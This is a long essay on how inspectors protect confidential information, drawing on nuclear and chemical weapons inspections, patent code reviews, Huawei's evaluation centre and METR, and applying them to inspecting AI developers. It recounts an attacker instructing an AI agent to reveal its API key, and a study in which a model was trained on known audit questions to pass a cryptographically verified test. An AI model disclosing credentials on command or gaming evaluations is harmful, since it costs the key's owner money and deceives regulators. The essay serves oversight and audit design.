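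A more modest complaint, that the agency's confidential reports leak to the press, is plainly true. In November 2026 a spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry said that the reports kept reaching Western media before their release, and blamed American and European pressure, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026). Two days earlier the Associated Press had described a confidential report on Iran the same day the agency sent it to member states (Los Angeles Times, *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The episode shows that a report sent to dozens of governments will not stay confidential, however careful the inspectors are. It doesn't show that inspectors leak, since any of the governments that received the report could have leaked it.

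The same report quotes a letter in which Iran raised a new worry. The United States had offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran wanted assurance that nobody would disclose or exploit what the agency knows. By then the agency had been unable for 17 months to check Iran's stockpile of near-weapons-grade uranium, which it would normally verify every month. Its last count was 972 pounds. Since the strikes of June 2025, its inspectors had visited only the nuclear power plant at Bushehr.

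*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling. Iran refused inspections again later that month. According to the Saudi newspaper Okaz's *Iran Defies the Atomic Agency and Refuses Inspection of Its Nuclear Facilities*, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said that the IAEA had no right to inspect the bombed sites unless it condemned the attacks, and Tehran argued that inspectors' findings could be used for new attacks.

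A state with something to hide would make the same argument, and Iran also demands an end to American threats, which no confidentiality rule could deliver. Still, its argument is a clear example of the transparency-security tradeoff, because an honest damage assessment could show a country planning more air strikes what it missed.

### American intelligence and the inspectors in Iraq

Iraq had made similar accusations in the 1990s, and some of them were correct. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to find and eliminate Iraq's banned weapons. It depended on governments for experts and equipment.

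UNSCOM's cameras eventually covered more than 300 Iraqi sites. At first inspectors drove out to collect the tapes, but in March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through relay stations that American technicians built and maintained. Gellman (1999), reporting for the Washington Post, found that these technicians were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas in the relays, some of them near hubs of the Iraqi army's microwave network. The antennas picked up military communications between commanders and their forces. These were of great value to American war planners but had very little to do with banned weapons.

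The American government told neither Rolf Ekeus, who ran UNSCOM until 1997, nor his successor Richard Butler. Gellman's sources said that the CIA did tell the American deputy who served both men, so that headquarters would not interfere. UNSCOM's technical staff noticed unexplained bursts of radio transmission when American U-2 spy planes flew over, but could not find the source.

Gellman relied on unnamed officials and on documents about a classified operation. Ekeus did not believe the story. He said the relays were in the open and under Iraqi control, and that Iraqi counterintelligence repeatedly took them apart and would have spotted anything that did not belong. A White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not discuss whether it had done so without UNSCOM's knowledge, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*.

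The American government did confirm that, in a separate operation, it had installed equipment at UNSCOM's request to intercept the coded radio messages of the Iraqi security services, which were hiding weapons from the inspectors. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the United States gave UNSCOM's leaders the material relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. These services also guarded Saddam Hussein, and newspapers reported that the intercepted material helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998.

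A company deciding whether to admit inspectors may find the operation that UNSCOM requested the more worrying of the two, because it didn't require anyone to deceive UNSCOM. UNSCOM needed help from a better-equipped partner, and the partner kept the leftover information. An AI inspectorate that borrowed a government's engineers, or ran an intelligence agency's software on a developer's machines, would expose the developer to the same risk.

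Vetting would not have stopped the technicians, because the government that could best vouch for them had sent them to spy. The more promising safeguard is for the inspectorate to employ its own staff. In March 1999, a United Nations panel recommended that UNSCOM use UN staff instead of experts on loan wherever possible (Springer, *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*). The panel also said that monitoring should serve only the Security Council's resolutions. The Council replaced UNSCOM that December with a new commission whose inspectors were UN employees.

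Hosts can also examine the equipment that inspectors bring, as the INF Treaty allowed. If Ekeus was right about the relays, Iraq had ample opportunity to examine them, and if Gellman was also right, it missed the antennas. An AI developer would probably do better, because its engineers can read an inspector's software line by line before running it, but only if the inspectorate provides the source code.

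### Breaking into the inspectorate

Outsiders can steal an inspectorate's secrets without help from its staff. In April 2018 four officers of Russian military intelligence parked a hired car at a hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, with equipment in the boot for intercepting wireless traffic and capturing passwords. Dutch military intelligence broke up the operation. The Netherlands expelled the men and in October made the affair public. When the men were caught, the OPCW was working on the poisoning in England of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal, for which Britain blamed Russia. Russia denied that the men had done anything wrong.

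As a member of the OPCW, Russia already received its reports, so the officers were presumably seeking information that members do not get. An intelligence service stopped them, but most inspectorates have no such protection. The organisations that examine AI models are mostly small and private, and they hold material that criminals and governments would want.

METR, an American nonprofit that tests what frontier AI models can do, is one of them. Developers give it access to unreleased models and sometimes to confidential information about how they work. In February 2026 it published an outline of how it protects both (METR 2026). It sorts information into six levels, from public to siloed within the organisation, and puts the level at the start of document and chat channel names so that nobody has to remember it. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff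 use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they call its developer "the playful-panda lab". Only the researchers evaluating a model can query it or see its answers, and they work on a secret copy of METR's analysis code.

METR checks the background and references of the people it hires. Each new employee then has individual training, in which a colleague asks them awkward questions so they can practise not answering. METR's policy also lists ways to give something away by accident. A meeting room's display may show the title of a calendar entry. If staff tell a journalist that METR does not have access to one model, then declining to comment on another suggests that it does have access to that one. Staff should also be careful about betting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. METR keeps a log of slips and near misses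 and reviews each one.

These precautions against loose talk are sensible, and more thorough than much of what the OPCW's confidentiality annex requires of individuals. In August, METR (2026) described the two incidents that followed, neither of which involved loose talk.

In March a researcher at METR was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, through a web page that was supposed to require a login. An AI model had written much of the code, and a flaw in it silently disabled the login. For several days anyone on the internet could reach the page. An attacker found it and told an agent to reveal its API key, the password that lets a program use a developer's models. Over three weeks the attacker used credits worth about 600,000 dollars. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations already use models heavily, and because the developer had provided the credits for free, so METR received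 no bill.

The stolen key worked only for public models. Need-to-know limits had kept the researcher from accessing anything sensitive, so the theft exposed no secrets.

In May, someone warned METR that hackers had chosen it as a target, apparently in search of money and perhaps of access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to probe its public systems, tried stolen passwords and sent deceptive messages to staff. During the same weeks, METR had accidentally left one of its databases open to queries through its public website, and a bug let any visitor who discovered this opening read unpublished results. The database was supposed to cover only public models, but some outputs from sensitive ones had ended up in it by mistake, so an outsider could in principle have read material that METR had promised to protect.

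The attackers tried this entry point in passing and, as far as METR and its security consultants can tell, did not find the bug. METR had closed the entry point when the warning came, then reopened it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent researcher eventually found and reported it, and METR paid a reward.

METR has since moved its public websites onto systems separate from its internal ones, and it now reviews the security of any application a researcher wants to put online. It has also hired a head of security, added alerts for unusual spending and key use, and shut down old infrastructure. It deserves credit for publishing the details, which few companies would have done. But its assurance that nobody read the sensitive outputs rests on its own logs and an investigation it commissioned, so the developers still have to take its word. The May incident also showed that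 under any system of confidentiality levels, a file in the wrong place gets the wrong protection.

### What the verifier takes on trust

The verifier worries that the inspector will report what somebody else wants. Ekeus faced this problem in 1991, when American team leaders reported their findings directly to Washington during one of the first controversial inspections in Iraq. He told Gellman that he put a stop to it.

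Influence from the inspected party is harder to see, because it usually works through dependence. The stolen credits are a small example, since an evaluator that is given $600,000 worth of computing by a developer has some reason to stay on good terms with it. METR also showed its account of the two incidents to several of the AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes before publication. This was reasonable because the companies' secrets were at risk, and there is no sign that it distorted the account. But a regulator relying on an evaluator's verdict would want to know who pays for the work and who reads the draft. The regulator could fund the inspections itself and rotate the staff so that nobody spends years with one company.

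Deception is a separate problem, because even honest inspectors can be misled, as the IAEA's were about Iraq's hidden weapons programme. In Iran, the agency's inspectors have yet to see an enrichment plant at Isfahan that the government disclosed only in June 2025. They were due to visit on the day the bombing started, and the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Expertise is the best protection against deception, so Iran's removal of enrichment specialists from the inspection team in 2023 did more harm than their number suggests.

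Confidentiality makes both problems worse because nobody can check an inspector's secret evidence the way scientists can check published data. A verifier can still have some of the work checked if the inspected party keeps the evidence under seal on its own premises, where a second inspector from a different employer can review it under the same restrictions. The company reveals nothing to the verifier, and the original inspector knows that someone may repeat the work. However, this exposes the secrets to one more person.

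### When does the threat of punishment prevent a leak?

The OPCW can discipline staff who leak, and American courts convicted Bansal and Gross. The reasoning behind such penalties is simple. Let *G* be what the inspector would gain from a leak, *p* the probability that someone catches and punishes them, and *F* what the punishment would cost them. A calculating inspector keeps the secret if

*pF* > *G*

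The risk of losing a career may well deter an inspector from selling an ordinary factory's secrets, since a rival might pay only a few thousand dollars for a recipe. Deterrence weakens as the secret becomes more valuable. The United States offered 20 million dollars for information about Iran. To be deterred from taking a payment that large, an inspector who put the chance of getting caught at one in ten would have to fear a loss worth more than 200 million dollars.

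No fine can reach that figure, because an inspector cannot pay more than they have. If *G* is larger than everything the inspector stands to lose, the condition fails even when punishment is certain (*p* = 1). Prison raises *F* a great deal for most people, and many would not risk it for any amount of money. But a government that buys secrets can offer the inspector a home where they cannot be extradited, which lowers both *p* and *F*.

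AI developers' secrets are in this range. Suppose a training technique would save a rival a billion dollars. An inspector who sold it would gain only what the rival was willing to pay, but even one per cent of the saving could bring the inspector 10 million dollars.

The American government made this calculation in the case of the Iraqi relays. Officials told Gellman that they had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control, but went ahead because the stakes were so high and discovery seemed so unlikely. The operation was discovered, and UNSCOM suffered much of the damage, although according to Gellman it had neither authorised the operation nor benefited from it. Fear for its reputation deters an inspectorate, but it does not deter an outsider that is risking the inspectorate's reputation instead of its own.

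Deterrence is even less useful against accidents. The inspectors who carried the Fordow pages to Vienna and the person who put sensitive outputs in METR's public database were not weighing gains against penalties. A threat of punishment may make people more careful, but it also gives them a reason to hide their mistakes. The IAEA admitted the error at Fordow, and two inspectors lost their access to Iran. The next inspector who finds a stray page in a briefcase may be tempted to say nothing. METR encourages staff to report lapses and praises those who handle secrets carefully. That seems the better policy for accidents, although it would be absurd for theft. An agreement needs to treat accidents and theft differently, and the inspected party has to accept that some leaks will go unpunished.

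Memory is the hardest case, because nobody can erase it. The danger is that inspectors will remember ideas, since no one can memorise a model's weights. An inspector who has read a developer's training code may know which of five plausible methods worked. If they later join a rival, they could leak this just by seeming unenthusiastic when a colleague proposes one of the other four, without handing over a document or deliberately breaking any rule. Nobody could prove this was a leak, so *p* is close to zero, and the inspector may not realise they are drawing on something they saw.

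An AI developer already trusts hundreds of employees with the ideas an inspector would see, and some of them leave for competitors every year, so one more person adds little to the risk. This is probably the best answer a regulator can give to a company that says inspection is intolerable. The argument is weaker for inspectors who visit every developer, because someone who knows the methods of five companies is worth more to a buyer than an employee of any one of them. It hardly applies to a military programme, whose staff do not normally go to work for an adversary.

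An inspectorate can also reduce *G* instead of increasing *F*. If one inspector reads the data records and another reads the training code, neither can sell the whole method. Some questions require no knowledge of the method. An inspector checking only whether the training data included viral genomes does not need to see how the model's layers connect.

Time also reduces the risk, because some secrets lose their value. A release date is worthless to a rival after the release, and a training technique is worth less once other companies discover it themselves. A cooling-off period before inspectors can work for a rival protects secrets that go stale during that period. AI moves so fast that a year or two might cover much of what an inspector remembers, provided that someone pays inspectors while they wait.

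Penalties can also fall on the buyer. Bansal and Gross got probation, while Goldman paid more than 86 million dollars for a leak that its own staff had reported. A company has far more to lose than an inspector does, and investigators can trace what it knew through its managers, lawyers and emails. The risk of a large fine for using a competitor's secrets would give a developer good reason to keep a former inspector away from the relevant team. This works only where one legal system can reach both the leaker and the buyer. A foreign government that received a secret would not face such a fine, which is why some proposals for inspections between rival states would keep the inspectors in quarantine.

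## How do outsiders already inspect secret code and training data?

In disputes between technology companies, American courts have for years let one company's experts read another's source code, the human-readable text of its programs. The accuser hires these inspectors, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention keeps the accuser's citizens off the inspection team. Companies put up with this because a judge sets the terms and can usually punish anyone who breaks them.

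### Reading a rival's source code

Parties to a suit in the Northern District of California, Silicon Valley's federal court, can adapt its model *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents*. Under the model order, the owner of the code puts it in a secured room, usually at its own lawyers' office, on a secured computer with no connection to the internet or any other machine. The other side's experts may read and search the code during business hours but may not copy any of it onto a device. The owner may watch them, but only to make sure they don't record or transmit the code.

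The experts can ask for paper copies of the limited passages they need for a court filing, a report or the questioning of a witness. They may not print code just to read it elsewhere. They must keep the pages locked up, make no scans and record the name of everyone who has inspected the code.

Companies often ask for further restrictions. In a 2013 patent case, a judge let Apple ban phones from the review room, where it promised to provide a landline, and make reviewers take notes on an encrypted computer that Apple supplied, according to K&L Gates' *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc*. The next year, Apple asked another judge to presume that printing more than 30 pages was excessive, and to cap the total at 250 pages or a tenth of the code, whichever was greater. The judge rejected these numbers as arbitrary, as K&L Gates' *Farstone Tech., Inc. v. Apple, Inc* (2014) records. Even so, Software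 Litigation Consulting's *Source Code & Software Patents*, a guide for lawyers and experts, describes court orders on code review as becoming more restrictive.

The model order bars employees of the company that brought the suit, including its in-house lawyers, from inspecting its rival's code. An expert must not have worked for either party or for a competitor of either, and must not expect to. The side that wants to use an expert sends the code's owner that person's CV, with a list of everyone who has paid them for work in the field over the past five years and every case in which they have testified. The owner then has 14 days to object. If the two sides cannot agree, the judge decides, and the owner has to prove that the risk of harm outweighs the other side's need for that expert. Iran did not have to prove anything similar when it removed the International Atomic Energy Agency's enrichment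 specialists.

The optional bar on later work forbids reviewers from helping to write or amend patents in the same field from the day they first see the code until two years after the case ends. Without it, they could draft a patent to cover what the rival was building. The bar is narrower than a cooling-off period because it lets them take a job with a competitor once the case is over.

These rules do not prevent every leak. In a suit between Apple and Samsung, Samsung's outside law firm gave Samsung's employees access to an expert report without fully redacting the confidential terms of Apple's patent licence with Nokia. In 2014 the court ordered the firm to pay about $2 million in legal costs. The firm had been careless with a file, which leaves a trail that an expert's memory does not.

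In litigation, unlike in most inspections, the owner's experts can read the same code as the accuser's experts and contradict them in front of the judge. They are likely to challenge a mistaken or dishonest reading, even though the public never sees the evidence.

### Searching OpenAI's training data

Lawyers in the copyright suits against OpenAI used the same method to inspect training data. In September 2024, those representing Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates and other authors agreed terms for what Futurism described as the first outside look at the company's data. They would work in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, on a computer with no internet access. TechStory reported that they could not bring phones or cameras and had to type their notes on a computer in the room. They could not copy training data into the notes, which they would transfer to another device each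 evening while OpenAI's representatives watched. A magistrate judge adopted the protocol, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024).

The New York Times and the Daily News, suing in New York, got a similar arrangement. At a hearing that September, OpenAI told the court that it had no tools for searching its training data efficiently. The judge agreed to its proposal for a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco where the newspapers' experts would search the data on laptops that OpenAI provided.

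The fullest account of what followed comes from one side, the News Plaintiffs (2026), a group that includes both newspapers. In July 2026 they asked the court to punish OpenAI for its conduct. They say they suffered nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week of the inspection, and that OpenAI refused to install some software they had supplied in advance and shut down searches that were still running.

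On 14 November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased the newspapers' programs and search results from one of two virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. The newspapers' lawyers and experts had already spent more than 150 hours searching, according to *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit*. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not the folder structure. eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* reports that the newspapers had to redo weeks of work. OpenAI replied that the newspapers had requested the configuration change that caused the loss.

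Even if OpenAI is right about that, the set-up was bad because the inspected party administered the machine that held the inspectors' work and could wipe it by accident. An AI inspectorate should keep a sealed copy of its results that neither side can alter alone. The copy could stay in the developer's building, so it need not reveal anything more.

The two sides then spent three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself. The News Plaintiffs say they received results nine months after the September hearing. By then, about 16 months had passed since the Times first asked for evidence of how OpenAI used its articles. A frontier developer may release several models in that time.

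The newspapers' most serious allegation is that the sandbox was unnecessary because OpenAI had already searched its data for their articles, starting before any of them sued. CNA's *New York Times-led group asks court to sanction OpenAI* reports that, according to the newspapers' filing, an OpenAI employee testified to such searches in April 2026. Much of the testimony is blacked out in the public version. OpenAI denies that it misrepresented its ability to search, according to an August report, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026). Whoever is right, an inspector would do well to begin by having the company state under oath what searches it has already run and what tools it has, because even an inspector with access to every file can waste months if they don't know that an index exists.

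Outsiders can also receive a copy of the data instead of inspecting it in a locked room. In the authors' case, a court ordered OpenAI to hand over the entire English Colang dataset, under security rules that the parties filed in secret. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes the judge as sympathetic to OpenAI's security worries but unwilling to let them block access. Handing over the data lets the experts use their own machines and tools, but it creates a second copy that somebody might steal.

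The newspapers also wanted to examine users' conversations to learn how often ChatGPT repeats their articles. They asked for 120 million conversations and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to hand over only those that involved the newspapers' work. In January 2026 the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld an order to produce all 20 million. He found that the smaller sample, the removal of personal details and the existing secrecy order protected users well enough, as *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) explains.

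By then OpenAI had delivered the sample, after using an AI tool to black out more than 19 billion passages, over a thousand per conversation. The magistrate judge called the result unusable, and a more readable version followed on 22 January.

OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The News Plaintiffs reply that the sample is skewed because OpenAI deleted and replaced more than a million of the conversations they had selected, and replaced another 731,402 after a processing error. The count therefore depends on how OpenAI stored and supplied the evidence as well as on how carefully its expert searched.

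The inspection stage is now over. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide without a trial whether training on copyrighted work is lawful, and on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). OpenAI argues that training on the articles was a lawful use of them. Publishers who claim rights in 10.8 million works are waiting for the ruling (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

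### Huawei's engineers and Britain's vetting

British telephone companies began buying equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei in the 2000s, and officials worried that Chinese intelligence might use it to spy on calls or disable the network. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where specialists could examine its source code and hardware on Britain's behalf. The building belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*. Huawei employed the few dozen staff, and the British government vetted them for access to top secret material.

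In 2013 a parliamentary committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government kept the arrangement but added an Oversight Board with seats for officials, telephone companies and Huawei. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, part of Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, later chaired the board. GCHQ took the lead in choosing the evaluation centre's senior staff, and outside auditors checked every year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering.

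The centre's staff worked for Huawei but still found serious faults in its software. In 2019 the board reported "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering. Skadden (2019), an American law firm, called the report the most detailed public expression of concern by any government. In one product's software, the engineers had found 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, some old enough to have publicly known flaws. According to Li and Soo, the board could offer only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risk, and it saw no material progress on the faults it had raised before.

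The next year's report described a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use, according to Converge Digest. Huawei repaired the flaw in Britain, but the repair introduced another major fault.

These findings are good evidence that an inspector paid by the inspected party can be independent, provided someone else controls vetting and senior appointments. They are weaker evidence that the centre could have detected a weakness planted by a spy. British officials did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects, but Huawei's code contained many mistakes, and a competent intelligence service would make a deliberate weakness look like one of them.

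The centre also struggled to show that it was inspecting the right software. Engineers write source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into a binary, the machine instructions that run on the equipment. Huawei gave the centre source code, but the telephone companies installed binaries. To show that the two matched, the centre had to compile the source code itself and get the same binary that was running in the network. The result can differ for innocent reasons, such as a different version of the compiler or a date that the compiler writes into the file, but any difference could also hide a deliberate change.

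Inspectors can check that the source code they reviewed matches the product in use if the build is repeatable, meaning that the same source code produces the same binary every time. Capacity Media reported in 2018 that the National Cyber Security Centre wanted repeatable builds for every Huawei product in Britain, which Huawei could not yet provide. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) recorded sustained progress on this during 2020, ten years after HCSEC opened, but no overall improvement in software quality that year. An AI inspector would face a similar problem, because the weights they examine may not be the weights that customers use.

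In July 2020 the British government ordered telephone companies to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. It cited new American sanctions, which would force Huawei to use chips that British officials could not vouch for. The centre had accurately reported the poor quality of Huawei's software to the government, but it could not make Huawei improve it.

### Microsoft's reading rooms for governments

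In 2003, Microsoft began letting governments read the Windows source code. NATO and a Russian government communications agency had already signed up when Microsoft announced the programme, according to Route Fifty's *Microsoft to let national governments review source code* (2003). Countries under American trade embargoes, such as Cuba and Iran, could not join. Each member decided whether Microsoft could disclose its participation, and Microsoft would not say whether the United States was a member.

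Members read selected code through a web portal, and Microsoft typically requires them to do so before they visit in person. Microsoft opened its first transparency center at its Redmond headquarters in 2014 and another in Brussels a year later, TechSpot reported. Microsoft's *Transparency Centers* lists five centers, including one in China. A newer Microsoft document, *Government Security Program*, lists four centers and more than 100 participating agencies, which pay nothing to take part.

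A centre has a private network with one rack of servers and eight workstations. Visitors can search the code, compile parts of it and use a disassembler to turn finished programs (binaries) back into readable instructions. They can also compare a binary with the one that Microsoft ships to customers, a check that the Huawei centre could not do for years. They may bring their own tools if Microsoft approves them. A visit lasts between one day and two weeks.

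Visitors cannot read all of Windows in two weeks. Common estimates put it at around 50 million lines of code, so eight people working for ten days would each have to read 625,000 lines a day. Visitors must therefore choose something small to examine, as in Microsoft's own examples, which include the source of the random numbers that encryption depends on.

The visiting governments have published very little about what they found, so it is hard to tell whether the programme has uncovered any serious fault. They also have mixed motives. An intelligence agency that discovers a hole in Windows can report it to Microsoft or keep it for breaking into computers. The American National Security Agency kept one for years. In 2017 hackers published the agency's tool for exploiting it, and others used that tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Nothing suggests that the agency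 found the hole through Microsoft's programme. But a government that inspects an AI model for dangerous abilities would face the same temptation, and a developer could reasonably ask inspectors to promise to report any weakness they discover.

### Time, money and tools

Huawei's centre has the best public record of finding serious faults, probably because its staff worked on the same company's products for years and reported to a board that published an assessment every year. They could return to a fault and see whether Huawei had fixed it. I doubt that they were cleverer than Microsoft's visitors. If a developer admits inspectors for only two weeks and they find nothing, that offers little reassurance.

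Permanent inspection is expensive, and whoever pays for it gains some influence. Huawei paid for the Banbury centre, which is why the parliamentary committee distrusted it. The newspapers paid their own experts, which kept the experts independent of OpenAI but meant that a long dispute could wear the newspapers down. The News Plaintiffs count at least fourteen motions, eleven hearings, six settlement conferences and hundreds of hours of work by lawyers and experts. A large newspaper can afford this, but a small regulator might give up. Delay is more expensive for the inspector than for the developer, so an agreement on AI inspections should make the developer pay for delays caused by its own equipment or objections.

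The host controlled the equipment in most of these cases. A developer has good reason to check an inspector's software, as the antennas hidden in the United Nations' relay stations in Iraq showed. But if it can refuse search tools, it can make a search too slow to be useful while still granting access to every file. The two sides could agree on a list of tools before the inspection, let the developer read the tools' source code, and give it a few days to justify any objection to a referee. In the OpenAI cases, the search took most of a year even with a referee who could compel cooperation.

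All these reviewers also had fairly easy questions to answer. Patent experts compare code with the written description of an invention, and the newspapers' experts looked for articles their clients had published. Huawei's examiners often looked for well-known types of programming mistakes. Inspectors could use the same approach to check a company's claim that it left viral genomes out of its training data, because public databases hold the genomes of known viruses, and biologists have long had software that finds both exact copies and close variants.

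A trained model is much harder to judge. Its weights are billions of numbers that no person wrote, and researchers can interpret them only in part, so inspectors can't just search them for whatever would make the model deceive its users. They also have to test its behaviour, as AI safety evaluators do. Unlike a search of every file for every article, this testing has no definite end, because an inspector who must decide whether a model would ever help to build a weapon can always think of another question to ask it.

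## What would an inspector need to see inside an AI developer?

What an inspector needs to see depends on the claim they are checking. To check the virus claim, they must search the training data but may not need to run the model. Finding out whether a model would help someone build a weapon requires running it, possibly without opening any training files.

A developer's assets also differ in how easily a visitor could carry them off. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Reading one weight per second would take a visitor more than 31,000 years, and the visitor would understand nothing from it. A valuable training method, however, may fit on a page.

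### Weights and checkpoints

Weights are the main evidence for claims about what a model can do. An inspector can ask the model questions and score its answers. With deeper access, they can also read its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers as it works) or fine-tune it (train it a little further). Fine-tuning helps because a model that refuses to answer a question may still be able to answer it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, say that fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper limit on a model's abilities.

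Checkpoints let the inspector compare versions of a model. A copy saved before refusal training shows roughly what a thief could get out of the model after stripping its safeguards, and the finished version shows what an ordinary customer could get.

Two terabytes of weights fit on a drive smaller than a phone, so the weights should stay on the developer's machines while the inspector works through an interface. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which an evaluator can run any process on the model without copying its weights. It also suggests limiting the network's speed. At one megabit per second, a thief would need about six months to send out two terabytes.

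These limits barely hinder an honest inspector, because a person who looks at raw weights learns almost nothing. Inspectors rely on software to interpret the weights, so a leak is more likely to come through the software than through what the inspector sees. A program that measures activations could hide pieces of the weights in its results. Outputs with nothing hidden in them can also reveal sensitive information. Log-probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each possible next word is, make tests more precise, but Charnock and colleagues cite research that used them to work out details of a model's size and architecture.

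The developer therefore has to vet the inspector's programs and limit what they send out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests software that lets a test run the model but not read individual weights, and that releases only a pass or a fail. A thousand such results carry at most a thousand bits of information, while the weights in this example hold 16 trillion. Pass-or-fail results are too restrictive for an inspector who wants to explore a model freely, because exploration means looking at results that nobody specified in advance. That inspector could see more detailed results on site and take away only the verdict.

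### Matching the inspected model to the one in use

Showing that the inspected model is the one in use is in one respect easier than it was with Huawei's software, because the weights are a large file. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, often 256 bits, that serves as its fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, while changing even one weight gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same fingerprint.

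Hashing a file of this size in one pass is slow. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a faster method that splits the data into chunks, hashes them all at once on the AI chips, and then hashes the list of results. The inspector would compute the fingerprint before testing the model and put it in their report. Months later, they or a colleague could compute it again on the machines that serve customers. Nobody can recover the weights from the fingerprint, so the regulator can hold a copy of the fingerprint. Harack and colleagues propose a registry that would list each model's fingerprint beside the tests it has undergone.

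A match shows that the approved file is on the machine, but the developer could still be using another model to answer customers. Under *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposed auditing scheme, the provider publishes a hash of its model and commits to the raw scores behind each answer. Auditors then check a random sample of answers against the model that matches the hash. Harack and colleagues sketch a quicker test, a random puzzle that a chip could solve in about 50 milliseconds only if it already had the right weights in memory. Loading a model takes at least seconds, so a developer running a different one could not swap in the approved model in time. They leave the puzzle's design to future work.

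A mismatch is weak evidence of cheating, because developers often round their weights to fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run, and any rounding changes the fingerprint. The inspector then has to test the rounded version separately or confirm that it came from the approved one. The fingerprint also covers only the weights, so a company can change the model's standing instructions, its safety filters or the tools it can use without changing the fingerprint. Any of these may matter as much to a user as the weights do. The inspector could fingerprint those files too, but a company that updates its filters weekly would then need a new inspection, or at least a new signature, every week.

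Most importantly, a matching fingerprint is not evidence that the test was good. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, studied audits in which cryptography guarantees that the tested model is the one in use. They took the role of a dishonest developer who knows the test data in advance and designs the training data around it. Their model's fingerprint would have matched throughout, yet the model scored over 99 per cent on the test and under 30 per cent on new examples of the same kind.

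### Test questions and evaluation results

The inspector therefore has to keep the questions secret, just as the developer has to protect its model. Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published auditing schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable to their attack, often because the schemes relied on public test data. They propose that the developer commit to a model before the auditor draws fresh questions. The auditor also can't keep reusing a set of questions once the developer has learned much of it. Good questions about biological weapons are expensive to write, so replacing them makes repeated inspections costly.

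Hidden questions are risky for the developer, which has to allow them onto its machines without reading them. Limiting the answers to pass or fail keeps the leak small, but even one bit can be valuable. Harack and colleagues give the example of a verifier that tests whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, from which a rival army would learn whether its vehicles could hide. They recommend letting both sides read the testing software while the questions stay secret, and suggest that experts from a neutral state could check the questions. That helps, but the developer then has to trust the neutral state.

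An inspector needs the developer's own evaluation results to check claims such as that the company tested a model for biological risk before release and that it scored below the danger threshold. The inspector compares the published summary with the full record to find any tests the company left out. They also read the test transcripts, because a low score can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers ran a poor test. According to Charnock and colleagues, some developers report only results with safeguards on, which makes a system look safer than it would be if someone broke them.

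A leaked transcript may reveal dangerous instructions or a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details that are not central to the results and reserving the riskiest reports for evaluators with strong security. The developer should not choose which transcripts the inspector reads. The inspector could pick them at random from a complete numbered list and read them on site, with the dangerous steps blacked out but the question, score and tester's notes visible. If a blacked-out passage decides whether the model passed, one specialist with the right clearance could read only that passage.

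### Training data

Training data can show what a developer included and left out, and whether its filters worked. Baker and colleagues point out that a company can break a rule about data in two ways. It can declare a false dataset, or it can declare the true one, including prohibited biological sequences, and hope that nobody notices. Searching the declared files can catch only the second kind. To catch the first, the inspector needs records that link the declared files to the training run, such as fingerprints that the training software takes of each file as it reads it.

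Software should do most of the searching. Harack and colleagues doubt that a person could learn much from a petabyte of data that their tools had not already found. The inspector should choose what to search for and make sure the search works, for instance by planting a few harmless marker sequences and checking that the software finds them. They should also read some files at random, because a search finds only what somebody thought to look for.

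Suppose that *k* of *N* files break the rule and the inspector draws *n* at random. The chance of drawing at least one bad file is

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

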